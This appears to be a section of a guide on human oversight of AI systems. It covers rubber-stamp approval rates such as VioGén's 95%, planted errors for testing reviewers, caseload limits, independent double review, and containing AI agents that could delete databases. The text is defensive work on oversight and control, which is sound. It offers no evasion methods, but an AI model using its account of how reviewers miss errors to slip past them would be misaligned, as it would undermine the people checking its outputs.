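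Overseers should be retrained, even if no session is scheduled, after events that can make their knowledge out of date, such as a system update, a new scanner, a change in the benefit rules or a long absence. An overseer's own reports may be the first sign of a problem. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs in real time from those who monitor the system over days or weeks and can have it retrained or redesigned. If nobody has the second job, an overseer can report the same error every week and nothing will change.

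### Signs that a programme is failing

Managers usually notice first that reviewers approve almost everything. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the TechDispatch report. As with the approvals in Claude Code, we can't tell whether that figure is alarming unless we know how often the system is right.

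Suppose overseers in two offices review the same 1,000 recommendations from a system, 50 of them wrong, and each office approves 950. In one office, the overseers object to exactly the 50 wrong recommendations. In the other, they object at random and catch two or three errors. Because the approval rates are identical, only planted errors or a review of past cases would reveal the difference.

When overseers object indiscriminately, it is easier to mistake this for success, as in the hypothetical suspicion course. The warning sign is that they object to more correct outputs. Managers often track the share of objections that prove justified, but that share also falls when an update makes the system more accurate, because there are fewer errors to find. It is safer to have experts review a random sample of outputs and count how many correct ones the overseers rejected. If the training caused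 the problem, adding more examples of correct outputs that look odd may help.

Officers may also improve only on the errors the programme teaches. In that case, the agency's hit rate will rise for irregular earnings and stay flat for everything else. This may be acceptable if the other errors are rare and minor. If they are serious, officers need more varied practice, and the agency should check whether its list is still current. The agency should also replace its planted errors regularly, because officers may remember them or describe them to colleagues.

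### When the task or the system has to change

Some failures will continue however good the course is. Suppose a benefits officer has 420 minutes a day to review 210 recommendations, and checking a claimant's income properly takes ten minutes. She can check 42, or one in five. Training may help her choose which cases to check, but the rest will go unchecked unless the office reduces her caseload, adds staff or finds a faster way to check.

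Even an overseer who notices a problem with an AI system's recommendation may go along with it. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair and some with recommendations from one that wasn't. According to the TechDispatch report, participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. The experiments didn't test training, but a lesson on discrimination is unlikely to outweigh what staff believe their employer wants. The employer has to change its targets and protect people who object.

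Overseers may be unable to follow what an AI agent is doing in time to stop it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that overseers can understand a system's relevant behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. An engineer whose agent can delete a customer database in one step needs a restriction on that command, a backup and a separate copy of the system for the agent to work in. With these in place, her training is more likely to be enough, because she no longer has to catch every serious mistake within seconds.

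A second overseer can help when individuals do the job fairly well but not well enough. If two officers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, only 9% of errors will get past both. But if each also objects to 10% of correct recommendations, at least one will object to 19%, and someone has to settle those cases. The misses won't be independent if both officers have seen the same persuasive recommendation. The TechDispatch report therefore distinguishes a second person who reviews the first one's decision from two people who judge the case without knowing each other's answer. Judging separately protects better against shared mistakes, especially if neither person sees the AI's answer first.

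If selected and trained people still fail a fair test after retakes, the organisation should narrow what the system does. For instance, officers could decide claims with irregular earnings themselves, without a recommendation from the system. Some systems shouldn't be used at all. The TechDispatch report says employers should reject outright software that claims to recognise job applicants' emotions. If the software's scores are unsound, a recruiter can't learn which ones to believe.
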